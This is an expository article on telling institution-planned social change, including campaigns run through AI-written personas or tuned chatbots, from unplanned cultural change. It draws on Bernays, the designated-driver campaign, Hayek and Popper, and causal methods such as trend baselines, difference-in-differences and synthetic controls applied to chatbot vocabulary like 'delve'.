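# Telling AI-driven social engineering from spontaneous social change, and how to detect it

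## What engineered and spontaneous social change mean

Social engineering, in the political sense, is a deliberate effort by an institution to shift attitudes, norms or behavior across a population. The institution may be a government, a company, a university or a campaign group, and it may work openly or in secret. (In computer security, the phrase means tricking someone into giving up a password.) Spontaneous change results from many people making separate choices and copying one another, without anyone planning the outcome. Slang and baby names mostly change this way.

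Artificial intelligence complicates the distinction because institutions can use it to persuade people, but it also changes how people write, play and work without anyone intending it to. Anyone who suspects that AI caused a sudden shift in opinion therefore has to establish separately whether it did, whether an institution intended the shift, and how much of the shift the institution's efforts explain.

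### From social engineers to the engineering of consent

The Dutch industrialist Jacques van Marken called for "social engineers" in a pamphlet that most accounts date to 1894, though KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, dates it to 1893. He thought employers needed experts in people as much as experts in machines. His own yeast factory in Delft gives an idea of what he meant. *The social engineer* (Van Uffelen, 2015) describes its works council, pension scheme, accident insurance and village of 78 workers' houses with shops and schools.

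It is less clear who coined the English phrase. Carlson (2005), in *Social Engineering 1899-1999*, credits the American reformer William Tolman, who in 1899 called social engineering the latest profession and described a Boston department store that wanted someone to look after its employees' needs. Carlson traced the term through 736 *New York Times* articles over a century. In 1934, after a labor settlement in the car industry, President Franklin Roosevelt could still boast of a new course in social engineering. By 1977 the newspaper was reporting the view that the term had become "a bad word", and in the 1990s Republicans and Democrats used it to attack each other. People now mostly use it for planning they dislike. The definition above carries no such judgment and covers both vaccination drives and propaganda ministries.

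*Masters of Crowds*, by Gehl and Lawson, describes how the ambition of social engineers grew from one factory to a whole nation. Early social engineers ran settlement houses for immigrants or reorganized work on the shop floor, so they reached only a neighborhood or a factory. Public relations practitioners, whose profession took shape in the 1920s, could reach the nation through newspapers, radio and film.

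Its best-known theorist, Edward Bernays, defined his subject in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) as the use of scientific principles and tried practices for "the task of getting people to support ideas and programs". The planner first counts the money, people and time available, then studies the subject, sets exact goals, and researches what the public believes and whom it listens to. The planner chooses themes, timing and media only after these steps. Much of the work goes through intermediaries. Bernays advised approaching editors, union officials, women's clubs and barbers' associations, partly to learn whether they would run information campaigns of their own. He also wrote that a leader "need not be visible or even audible to his audiences".

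A campaign that follows that advice is hard to detect. If it succeeds, most people hear its message from a barber or a club secretary who sincerely believes it, and the planner takes no part in the conversation. Bernays saw nothing sinister in this. He called the engineering of consent "the very essence of the democratic process", because elected leaders have to win support by persuasion and often cannot wait for everyone to master the facts. He conceded that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully. Technique alone is therefore poor evidence of purpose. Philosophers have long disputed whether a planned order can improve on an unplanned one, but whether somebody tried to bring about a particular change is a question of fact.

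### How culture changes when nobody plans it

Researchers in cultural evolution study how habits, words and ideas become more or less common as people learn from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) defines culture, in a way typical of the field, as information that people acquire from others, through teaching, imitation and the like, and that can affect their behavior. A variant is one of several competing versions of a habit, word or idea. "Sneaked" and "snuck" are variants, as are shaking hands and bowing.

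Social change requires variants and their transmission from person to person. Which variants spread then depends on selection and drift. Selection is a systematic tendency for people to adopt one variant over its rivals, whatever the reason. Darwin endorsed the idea that shorter and easier words tend to prevail in a language. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* lists other reasons for adopting a variant: people may find it attractive in itself, copy someone with prestige, or copy whatever is already popular. Selection can also act after people have learned a variant. A home cook learns many recipes but makes most of them only once or twice, and only the few the cook keeps making last.

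Drift is change caused only by chance in copying. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* recounts that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman gave the idea a precise form in 1981 by borrowing the mathematics of population genetics. Suppose half of a village says "sneaked" and half says "snuck", and each of 100 children, with no preference for either word, picks up the form that one randomly chosen adult uses. The share of "snuck" among the children will still typically differ from one half by about five percentage points, because the standard deviation of the new share is √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the old share and N is the number of learners. With 10,000 children, the typical difference is half a point. Over enough generations one word disappears, and the chance that a given word survives equals its starting share. Chance alone can therefore change usage completely, though this takes a very long time in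 a large population.

These processes can all happen without a planner, but a planner can also use them. A campaign can introduce a variant, pay to spread it, or hire a celebrity to promote it because people tend to copy those with prestige. Showing that selection favored a variant rules out chance, but it doesn't establish whether the selecting force was convenience, fashion or a government ministry.

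Besides planning and copying, social change can come from common response, in which many people change in the same way because the same conditions changed for them. When the price of gasoline doubles, millions of people drive less in the same month, and they would do so even if they never spoke to each other. This looks like coordination because the change is sudden, widespread and uniform. Common response and copying can overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people rarely learn anything about their surroundings entirely free of others' influence, and a driver may hear about car-pooling from a neighbor. Someone may also have changed the conditions deliberately. If a government raises the cigarette tax to make people smoke less, the smokers' common response is a result of social engineering, but the same response to a price increase caused by a bad harvest is not.

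### A planned norm that came to feel natural

The American "designated driver" shows how these processes mix. A designated driver is the one person in a group who agrees not to drink and to drive the others home. In 1988 the Center for Health Communication at Harvard's school of public health, under Jay Winsten, openly set out to import the practice from Scandinavia. The center's research director said in The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program* (1988) that it hoped "to affect a fundamental shift in social norms", and Winsten spoke in much the same terms in the Crimson's *Designated Driving Comes to Prime Time* (1988).

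The method was close to Bernays's. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project*, the project's staff spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood meeting 250 influential people one by one. They asked writers for a line or two of dialogue, which could fit into a script without changing its plot. Over four years, more than 160 prime-time programs, including *Cheers* and *L.A. Law*, had such lines or whole subplots, and the three big networks ran public service announcements. Industry estimates put the donated airtime at over $100 million a year. By 1991, the term "designated driver" was in a Random House dictionary.

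Behavior also changed. In national roadside surveys, where researchers stop drivers on weekend nights for a confidential breath test, the share who described themselves as designated drivers rose from 5% in 1986 to 24.7% in 1996. The share with any alcohol in their blood fell from 25.9% to 16.9%. Alcohol-related traffic deaths fell by 25% between 1988 and 1992, while other traffic deaths fell by 5%.

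We can be much surer that the campaign had a plan than of how much of this change it caused. The account comes from the institution that ran the campaign, and the 1986 survey predates the launch by two years. Other forces pushed in the same direction. Mothers Against Drunk Driving had been lobbying since 1980, and states raised their minimum drinking ages mostly between 1984 and 1987, which changed conditions for all young drivers at once. The Harvard Business School case study, reprinted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, says that the evaluation had no comparison group of people the campaign had not reached, and that this rules out a definitive judgment on traffic deaths. The growth in designated driving is easier to credit to the campaign, because stricter laws alone do not give people the phrase "designated driver" or the custom of taking turns.

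The norm later persisted without the campaign. In a 2008 survey, 72% of Americans aged 21 to 24 said they had served as a designated driver in the past year. The oldest of them had been small children when *Cheers* carried the message, so most must have picked up the habit from friends, parents and older students. By 2018, a Boston television station called the term "part of our culture" and assumed that viewers did not know where it came from, in a report posted by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2018). A survey taken in 2008 would have found sincere people copying one another and no trace of a planner, because the evidence of planning was in documents and newspaper interviews from twenty years earlier.

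### How AI enters

Television transmitted the designated driver message but didn't create it. AI systems can do more than transmit messages. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines" and argues that machines now take part in every stage of cultural evolution. Image generators and game-playing programs produce new cultural variants. Chatbots pass on what they absorbed from human text to their users. Recommender systems, the software that decides what appears in a feed, select which variants people see and whom they learn from.

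An institution can use these abilities to change minds covertly. It has a language model write posts and comments, then publishes them through personas, which are accounts with invented names, faces and life stories. Bernays had to win over real group leaders, but an operator of personas can fake both the leaders and their followers. If people tend to copy what is popular, fake popularity may influence them even when no single post persuades anyone.

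Deliberate tuning needs no fake accounts. The owner of a chatbot or a feed, or a government with power over the owner, adjusts the system to favor a view. This can mean ranking some posts higher in a feed, giving a chatbot standing instructions that users do not see, or training it with human raters who reward one kind of answer. Tuning need not be hostile or hidden. Brinkmann and colleagues discuss feeds that designers could build to promote mutual understanding across social divides. Under the definition above, building such a feed would also be social engineering if the aim was to change how a population thinks.

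The remaining route is the AI side effect, a social change that widely used AI systems cause and nobody intended. The game of Go is an unusually well-measured case. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, with moves that experts found alien. Researchers later used a strong Go program to grade the decisions of professional players since 1950. They found that decisions improved very little until 2016, then improved suddenly. Part of this was imitation of AlphaGo, but players also began to make moves unlike those of either the program or earlier humans. AlphaGo's builders wanted to win at Go, and the new style of human play was a by-product. Chatbots may have had a similar effect on vocabulary, with some of the words they use unusually often spreading among human speakers.

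Social media feeds show why intended effects need to be distinguished from side effects. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that companies often tune feeds to hold users' attention, for profit, and that this can favor threatening or morally charged posts and make outrage seem more normal to users than it is. The company planned the tuning, but any outrage it did not plan is a side effect, even if it was foreseeable.

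Machine culture also affects the tools for studying it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture, because the models researchers use to measure what people think are the same technology that now talks to those people. The paper compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and argues that as the measurements get sharper, forecasts of where a culture is heading get worse. This is only an analogy, with no formula for how much worse, but it gives a reason not to treat a language model as an outside observer of a public that language models have already influenced.

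Whether AI played a part and whether anyone planned the change are separate matters, and all four combinations occur or easily could.

| | An institution planned the change | Nobody planned the change |
|---|---|---|
| **AI played a part** | A ministry uses AI-written personas to build support for a war (hypothetical) | Professional Go players change their style after AlphaGo |
| **AI played no part** | Harvard and the television networks promote the designated driver | A shorter word displaces a longer one in everyday speech |

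Most confusion in this area comes from reading the top row as a single cell and assuming that if AI played a part in a change, someone planned it. A researcher who finds machine-written text throughout a debate has learned that AI was involved, but not whether anyone planned the change. The text could come from thousands of unconnected people asking a chatbot to polish their comments, or from a single ministry. The opposite mistake is to conclude that an institution didn't engineer a change because there is no sign of AI. The designated driver campaign was engineered without AI, using scriptwriters and posters.

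A case can also move from one category to the other. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot, through an accident of training, nudges users toward one side of a political question. Until then, the nudge is a side effect. If the company keeps it because it likes the result, the change from that point on is social engineering, even though the software and the public's behavior look the same as before. Only evidence of what the company knew and why it left the system alone could distinguish the two.

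## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

The claim that an institution engineered a social change combines five simpler claims: that the institution intended the change, that it acted on that intention, that its actions reached people, that those actions caused a stated share of the change, and that its role was open or secret. Each needs its own evidence, and some can be true while others are false. Disputes about engineered change often stall because one side has shown that a plan existed, the other has shown that the plan made little difference, and both think they have settled the dispute.

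### One campaign, five claims

Suppose that in January a trade association of bottled-water companies decides to make people in one province distrust their tap water. It runs 2,000 personas in local discussion groups until June, with a language model writing their posts. In March a water main bursts, and the authorities tell everyone to boil their water for nine days. The share of adults who tell surveys they distrust tap water rises from 20% in January to 32% in June. A journalist obtains the association's plan and reports that the industry has used AI to turn the province against its water.

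The same main supplies a neighboring province, which the association ignored. Distrust there rose from 20% to 31%.

| Claim | What an investigator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The association intended the change | Its written plan gives greater distrust as the goal | True |
| It acted | Account records show the personas posting from January to June | True |
| Its acts reached people | Only 5% of adults saw any of the posts | True, barely |
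| Its acts caused most of the rise | Distrust rose almost as much next door, without the campaign | False |
| It hid its role | None of the posts mentioned the association | True |

The best estimate is that the campaign caused 1 of the 12 points. The journalist should already have been cautious because the posts reached only 5% of adults. The posts could directly change the minds of at most that 5%, so a larger effect would have required readers to pass the message on.

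Suppose also that a popular chatbot, because of outdated training data, gave people in both provinces a false warning about lead pipes, and that this warning explains 5 of the 11 points by which distrust would have risen anyway. AI then caused half of the 12-point rise, with 5 points coming from the chatbot and only 1 from the association's personas, so the journalist was right that AI mattered but wrong about the industry. The chatbot's 5 points are an AI side effect.

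We can't infer how much the association achieved from whether it hid its role, but secrecy affects what we can conclude when a search finds no evidence. An open campaign leaves announcements and published budgets, so their absence is strong evidence against one. A hidden campaign would not leave these, so anyone who alleges one has to say what other traces it would leave, such as payments to a contractor.

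### Why an orderly outcome does not prove a plan

An orderly result is not enough to show that someone planned it. Literature of Liberty's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* (1982) opens with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that when we see things or people in good order "we instinctively assume that someone has intentionally placed them in that way".

The economist Friedrich Hayek blamed the habit of dividing all phenomena into "natural" and "artificial", which he traced to the ancient Greeks. He called the division misleading in *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design*, a 1967 essay that the website Contemporary Thinkers excerpts. Language fits neither category, because people make it but nobody designed it. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* places such things in a "third realm", between legal codes, which people write deliberately, and the weather,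 which exists without them. Hayek thought social theory had a subject only because this realm exists. In a 1973 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes, he noted that people had once believed "some genius of the past" invented language and morals.

Hayek's argument shows that order can arise without a designer, but not that any particular case of order did. Languages usually change without a plan, but the Turkish government changed the country's alphabet in 1928 and then set out to replace thousands of Arabic and Persian words. A historian who knew only that Turkish vocabulary had changed quickly could not tell whether the change was planned from how languages usually change.

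The philosopher Karl Popper attacked the inference from outcome to planner more directly. He used the name "conspiracy theory of society" for the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and who "planned and conspired to bring it about". Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, sets out Popper's reasons and replies to them. Popper accepted that conspiracies are common but argued that few succeed, because actions have unintended consequences. If he was right, the fact that an outcome suits somebody is weak evidence that they produced it.

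Pigden agrees that the theory is false but thinks almost nobody holds it. It is absurd to suppose that every social event is a successful plot, but we can't conclude anything from this about a particular alleged plot. Failed plans can also change history. In 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and their failure led to the collapse of the Soviet state. Some plots succeed, as when English nobles and army officers secretly arranged with William of Orange to replace James II in 1688. Popper's defenders answer that he was criticizing social scientists who stop as soon as they have found somebody's intention, and that he never meant to rule out particular conspiracies. On that reading, the two sides have little to disagree about here. An interested party's plan is a possible cause, and the investigator still has to trace its effects.

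Pigden also shows that skeptics can make their position impossible to refute. If a plan counts as a failure whenever something the planners disliked happens later, every plan eventually fails. Someone who says a campaign failed therefore has to specify the outcome and the period just as carefully as someone who says it worked.

His best example is a royal pay raise. When George II came to the British throne in 1727, Parliament voted him a far larger Civil List, the monarch's regular income, than any king before him had enjoyed, though hardly anyone liked him. He had delayed announcing who would be his chief minister, and rival factions bid for his favor with public money. Pigden offers three explanations:

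- **Design.** Someone close to the king, probably Queen Caroline, saw that delay would pay and arranged it.
- **Exploited indecision.** The king really was undecided, and someone noticed the advantage and advised him to keep people guessing.
- **Luck.** The king took a long time to make up his mind, and the money followed.

Lord Hervey, the courtier who recorded the episode, declined to choose between design and luck. He suspected that historians, himself included, credit prudence for what was "only owing to an accident". All three explanations imply the same delay and the same vote in Parliament, so studying the size of the allowance would not help us choose between them. Pigden suggests that memoranda between the king and queen, remarks that other courtiers overheard, and signs of whether the queen cared about money might help. A company that keeps its chatbot's accidental slant is exploiting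 an accident, as the queen may have done.

### What an unplanned explanation has to show

Saying that nobody planned a social change does not explain how it happened. In 1978 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described what such an explanation needs, using Adam Smith's phrase "invisible hand" for a process that produces order without anyone directing it. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) quotes and revises her account. The explanation starts before the pattern exists, with individuals who have their own beliefs and goals, none of which includes the pattern. It then identifies a mechanism that "aggregates the dispersed actions of individuals into the overall pattern", and follows it stage by stage until the pattern is complete. Each stage should sound like the ordinary course of events. Curren adds that one also has to know why people's choices at one stage lead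 to those at the next.

Ullmann-Margalit's fullest example is a model of residential segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the model, 35 white and 35 black households are placed in random order along a line. Each household wants its color not to be in the minority among nine houses, its own and the four on either side, so it is content even if four of its eight neighbors are of the other color. Households that are not content move to the nearest spot where they would be. After two rounds of moves, everyone is content and the line consists of six segregated clusters. Nobody wanted the clusters, and each household would have accepted an evenly mixed set of neighbors.

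On a map, those clusters would look as if an official had planned them. But the model proves only that segregation can arise this way. In American cities, racially restrictive deeds and discriminatory mortgage rules also separated people by race, and did so on purpose. Different processes can produce the same pattern, which is called equifinality, so a map of clusters can't show which process produced them. Ullmann-Margalit allowed that an invisible-hand explanation can be well constructed and still be false. To find out whether it is true of a given city, a researcher has to check who moved, when, what they wanted, and whether a bank or landlord had already narrowed their choices.

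One of her conditions was that the people involved neither foresee the result nor intend it. Curren thinks this is too strict, because a trader may foresee that the price of beets will reach a certain level, and even try to push it there, without affecting the market. Curren instead requires that no single person or group combine foresight, effort and power. The bottled-water association foresaw the rise in distrust and tried to bring it about, but it had very little power over the outcome, so by this test the rise was mostly unplanned.

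Ullmann-Margalit also described a second kind of invisible-hand explanation, of why a practice lasts. The rain ceremonies of the Hopi, for example, may have persisted because they regularly bring scattered members of the group together, but that would not explain who started them. A later paper, *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997), argued that conservatives' use of the invisible hand against social planners depends on confusing the two kinds of explanation. The same confusion can affect claims about social engineering. The American designated driver custom owed much to a campaign at first and later spread from friend to friend, so whether somebody engineered it depends on which years one asks about.

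### The objection that there is no natural baseline

Some people reject the whole inquiry because they think culture has no natural course to disturb. Schools, markets, churches and media shape people from childhood. If all change results from influence, they argue, then calling some of it "engineered" only expresses dislike of whoever did the influencing.

The premise is correct, and it is a good reason to stop using the word "natural". But the inquiry only needs an estimate of what would have happened without this particular actor, called a counterfactual baseline, and that doesn't require an untouched society. In the invented case, the baseline is the same province with the same schools, burst main and bottled-water advertisements, but without the 2,000 personas. The attributable change is the difference between this baseline and what people observed.

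Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, use this definition in their theory of how AI-written phrases become standard in a field such as scientific writing. Their baseline is the language the field would have had if nobody had taken up any machine-generated material, including the changes that fashion and institutions would have caused anyway. They respond similarly to the objection that AI is nothing new, agreeing that print, dictionaries and search engines also shaped language but limiting their claim to what generative AI adds.

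Defining the baseline still requires choosing what to remove. One option is to remove only the association's posts. Another is to remove the association itself, in which case its member companies might have run their own campaigns. Liapis and Panagopoulos instead remove all machine-written text, which would include the chatbot's false warning as well as the personas, so their baseline would measure the effect of AI rather than that of the association. No single baseline is correct in general. Each answers a different question, so people who use different ones will get different numbers from the same data.

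The objection is still strong against claims about old and pervasive influences. Nobody can say with any precision what France would be like without two centuries of state schooling, because there is no France without it to compare. The effects of a six-month campaign in one province are much easier to assess. AI's influence may be getting harder to assess as AI becomes part of ordinary life everywhere and researchers run out of places without it to compare.

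### The objection that planners only amplify

Someone could also accept that planners exist but doubt that anyone can separate their work from everyone else's. Campaigns do best when they build on what people already feel. The association chose tap water because some residents were already uneasy about old pipes. If its posts expressed that unease, the resulting opinion seems both engineered and spontaneous, and the choice of label looks arbitrary.

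It is arbitrary, which is why it is better to estimate a share. If *S* is the level of distrust at the start, *O* the observed level at the end and *B* the baseline level at the end, then:

attributable change = *O* − *B*

share of the change = (*O* − *B*) / (*O* − *S*)

For the association this gives (32 − 31) / (32 − 20), or about 8%.

When a campaign amplifies the effect of a real event, their shares of the resulting change can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that in another province a burst main alone would have raised distrust by 4 points, a campaign alone would have done nothing, and the two together raised it by 12. Without the campaign, 8 of the 12 points disappear, so its share is 67%. Without the burst main, all 12 disappear, so its share is 100%. The campaign could work only on people whom the burst main had already worried. The shares therefore add up to 167%, because 8 of the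 points needed both causes and are counted in both shares. They cannot be drawn as slices of a pie, but the campaign's effect is still definite, because without it distrust would have risen by 4 points instead of 12.

Two simultaneous campaigns can also each have a share of zero even though their combined share is 100%. This happens when either alone would have produced the full 12 points, so removing just one changes nothing. An investigator who suspects this should treat the two as one actor and estimate their combined effect.

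An influence operation can amplify a view heavily without affecting opinion if it only repeats what people already think and would have gone on thinking. Liapis and Panagopoulos make a similar distinction between machine text that transforms a field's language and machine text that only reproduces it, by supplying phrases people would have used anyway. Reproduction leaves word frequencies unchanged, so only records of where the text came from would reveal it, not a comparison with the baseline.

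A campaign can also matter by preventing a change in opinion. If distrust stays at 20% when it would otherwise have fallen to 12%, the change attributable to the campaign is 8 percentage points. Because the observed change is zero, the formula for the share divides by zero, so the claim should be stated in percentage points instead.

Estimating a share is enough to decide whether the industry made a province distrust its water, because that claim is about the population. It doesn't tell us whether any one resident's distrust is really their own, and perhaps no evidence could.

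### A template for a testable claim

Even a careful definition can make part of a claim untestable. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) defines its title term as a process in which AI agents gradually take over the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture. Under this definition, culture no longer primarily serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people "can no longer recognise the displacement as such". If people say they are content with their culture, a believer can treat that as a symptom, so it is hard to think of a survey answer that would count against the claim.

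Other parts of Sahoo's account are testable. He proposes an index that combines, among other things, the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people and the share of distribution decisions made by people rather than AI systems. If those shares held steady for years, that would be evidence against displacement, but the shares could not show whether people had lost the ability to notice displacement.

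Liapis and Panagopoulos say more carefully what would prove them wrong. They exclude any change that lacks a plausible path from machine-written text, through people's adoption of it, to lasting use. Without that condition, they write, the concept could become "a retrospective label for any linguistic change" since generative AI arrived. They also list findings that would refute or limit their account. Two of these apply to almost any claim of engineered change: the change was just as large where exposure was low, or it began before the supposed cause. Another finding, that the machine-derived phrases disappeared after the occasions that produced them, would count against a lasting effect but not a brief one.

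A testable claim about social engineering needs an actor, means, a population, an outcome, a period and a share:

> Between [start] and [end], [actor] used [means] to change [outcome] among [population], and this caused at least [share] of the observed change.

The journalist's claim about the water is now that, between January and June, the bottled-water association used 2,000 AI-written personas to raise the share of the province's adults who distrust tap water, and that this caused at least half of the rise. Distrust rose by 12 points, so the claim fails if distrust would have risen by more than 6 points without the personas. The investigator should write down this threshold before seeing the neighboring province's results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why that province was a bad comparison.

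The threshold also has to be large enough for the data to detect. Suppose each of the four surveys, two in each province, had 4,000 respondents. Sampling error on the estimated effect would be about 2.7 points in either direction, so an estimate of 1 point is compatible with anything from −1.7 to 3.7. If the neighboring province is a fair comparison, that is enough to reject the claim that the campaign caused at least half of the rise, but it leaves open whether the campaign had any effect.

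The association's intention needs a separate sentence, because no comparison between provinces could refute it. The claim is that the association already intended to make people distrust their tap water when it launched the personas. Minutes showing that it commissioned the posts only to advertise a new bottle would refute this claim, even if the posts had doubled distrust.

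## Estimating what would have happened without AI

Researchers with the right data can measure the observed outcome *O* in the formula for attributable change, *O* − *B*, but they have to estimate the baseline *B* because nobody can observe it. In the invented bottled-water case, the neighboring province served as the baseline. Finding a baseline for chatbots is harder because OpenAI released ChatGPT to much of the world on the same day, November 30, 2022. Researchers can still estimate *B* by extending the earlier trend, comparing groups that took up AI at different rates, or building an artificial comparison case from things that AI should not have affected.

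### Extending the earlier trend

The simplest baseline assumes that things would have gone on changing as they were. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, built one from 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. (LLM stands for large language model.) For each word, they calculated *f*, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. They ignored 2023, which chatbots could already have affected, and projected 2024 from the two years before:

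*B*₂₀₂₄ = *f*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*f*₂₀₂₂ − *f*₂₀₂₁, 0)

Suppose a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.2% in 2022. Continuing that rise of 0.2 percentage points a year gives a baseline of 2.6% for 2024. If the word actually appeared in 5%, the excess is 2.4 points. For a word in decline, the formula projects no further fall, so the estimated excess is lower than it would be if the decline were projected forward.

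In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as projected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. If language models are the only reason for that excess, they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. But many AI-edited abstracts do not contain "potential", so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts containing at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate list of 10 common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Their main estimate, the average of the two, is that language models processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

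To trust this estimate, we need to know how often word use jumps without AI. A placebo test runs the same analysis on dates or cases where no effect should exist, to see how often it finds one anyway. Kobak and colleagues repeated their analysis for every year from 2013 to 2023. No word exceeded its baseline by more than one point between 2013 and 2019, but many did during the pandemic. Using the same threshold for both years, they found 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024.

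The method therefore detects vocabulary changes caused by a pandemic as readily as those caused by chatbots, so the researchers told them apart by the kind of word that became more common. Almost all the excess words during the pandemic were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while almost all those in 2024 were style words, two-thirds of them verbs. A new disease gives scientists a reason to write "respiratory" more often, but not "showcasing". The extra style words could still come either from authors pasting in a chatbot's sentences or from authors picking up its vocabulary and writing unaided. Kobak and colleagues expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower, but their data cannot separate the two.

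The excess also understates how many authors used AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why with the word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33%. Since a third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, AI could add it only to the other 67%. The 17-point excess therefore means that at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts were written with AI help. In general, the share is at least (*O* − *B*) / (1 − *B*), where *O* is the observed share of abstracts containing the word and *B* is the projected share. Using many words combined, this correction and a new set of full papers, they estimated that AI use had reached 89% in December 2025. A small change in word use attributable to AI is therefore compatible with widespread AI use.

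Trend baselines fail when another event, such as the pandemic, happens at the same time, or when the old trend would have changed anyway. Their errors also grow over time. If the estimated slope is wrong by 0.1 points a year, the baseline is wrong by 0.2 points after two years and by 1 point after ten. Holzwarth and colleagues, who fitted their trend to 2018–2022, acknowledge that it becomes less certain the further they extend it. By 2025, people may have been copying chatbots' style in their own writing or deliberately avoiding it, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

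### Comparing faster and slower adopters

A comparison group can absorb some of these problems. If a pandemic or a fashion affects two groups equally, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes it. This is called difference-in-differences:

attributable change = (change among adopters) − (change among non-adopters)

The bottled-water estimate used this method. The two groups can start at different levels, but they must be on parallel paths, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount without the influence.

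Few groups now use no AI, so researchers have to compare heavy users with lighter ones. Scientific authors could be compared this way. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 language models helped with 37% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% of papers from elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of papers ending with a call for interdisciplinary research rose by 5.5 points in the first group and 9 points in the second. The 3.5-point difference understates AI's full effect because both groups used it. If the effect is proportional to adoption, a 35-point difference in adoption produced 3.5 points, and universal adoption would produce 10. AI then accounts for 3.7 points of the rise in the first group and 7.2 in the second, which leaves 1.8 points in each for everything else.

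That calculation could be wrong in several ways. Authors outside the English-speaking countries might already have been changing their style faster, for instance because more of them were paying for professional editing. The adoption figures could also be wrong. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use chatbots just as often but be better at deleting the unnatural words, in which case the true difference in adoption is smaller than 35 points.

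AI's influence also spreads from one group to the other. A scientist who never uses a chatbot still reads papers by people who do. If light users pick up the new habit from heavy users, the difference between the groups shrinks and the researcher underestimates the effect.

A sudden local ban allows a cleaner comparison because it changes who has access regardless of who wants it. In April 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. Four weeks may be long enough to affect how quickly people write, but it is very short for a social norm to change. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest looking instead at institutions that restrict or require AI tools. That would allow longer comparisons, though an institution that bans chatbots probably also differs in other ways from one that requires them.

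### Building a comparison out of unaffected words

When no single group makes a good comparison, a weighted mix of several, called a synthetic control, may do better. In a well-known 2010 study, Alberto Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect of California's tobacco control program by comparing the state with a "synthetic California", a mix of other states that had tracked the real one before the program began. The cases in the mix are called donors.

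*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used words in place of states to test whether ChatGPT had changed how people talk. A version dated July 2026 greatly enlarged the study. Unscripted speech avoids the ambiguity in Kobak's abstracts, since nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into it. The team collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026 and dropped those without a real exchange between speakers. They then removed scripted shows using a classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations and filler words. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, and 824,634 episodes remained.

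The analysis of "delve" went as follows.

1. **Find the words ChatGPT prefers.** The team asked GPT models to polish thousands of human texts, almost all from before ChatGPT, and compared the vocabulary before and after. When GPT-3.5 polished research abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold.
2. **Choose donors.** They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because someone who starts saying "delve" may stop saying "explore". They kept only words that GPT neither favors nor avoids, and from these took the 100 whose use had moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before the release.
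3. **Set the weights.** A computer chose weights that made the blend follow "delve" as closely as possible before the release. No weight could be negative, and together they had to add up to one. Five words, "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", received 82% of the total.
4. **Extend the blend.** The same weights, applied to what the donors did after the release, give the baseline for "delve".

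In symbols, *B*ₜ = *w*₁*x*₁ₜ + *w*₂*x*₂ₜ + … , where *x* is the logarithm of the share of episodes in month *t* that contain a donor word and *w* is that word's weight.

"Mars" can help predict "delve" because donors need a similar history of use, and a similar meaning would be a drawback. The design rests on three assumptions: that speakers did not change their vocabulary in anticipation of ChatGPT, that the blend fitted well for a long time before the release, and that ChatGPT did not change how often people used the donors. Yakura and colleagues regard the last as critical, because a chatbot could in principle shift all of language. If ChatGPT also made people say the donor "convey" more often, the baseline is too high and the estimate too low, whereas if newly popular words replaced "convey", the estimate is too high.

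### What happened to "delve"

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The results for other podcasts were less clear.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
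| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample across categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early rise is clear in science and technology, borderline in business and education, and absent in sports. This is roughly the order one would expect if the word spread from people who read a lot of AI-edited prose.

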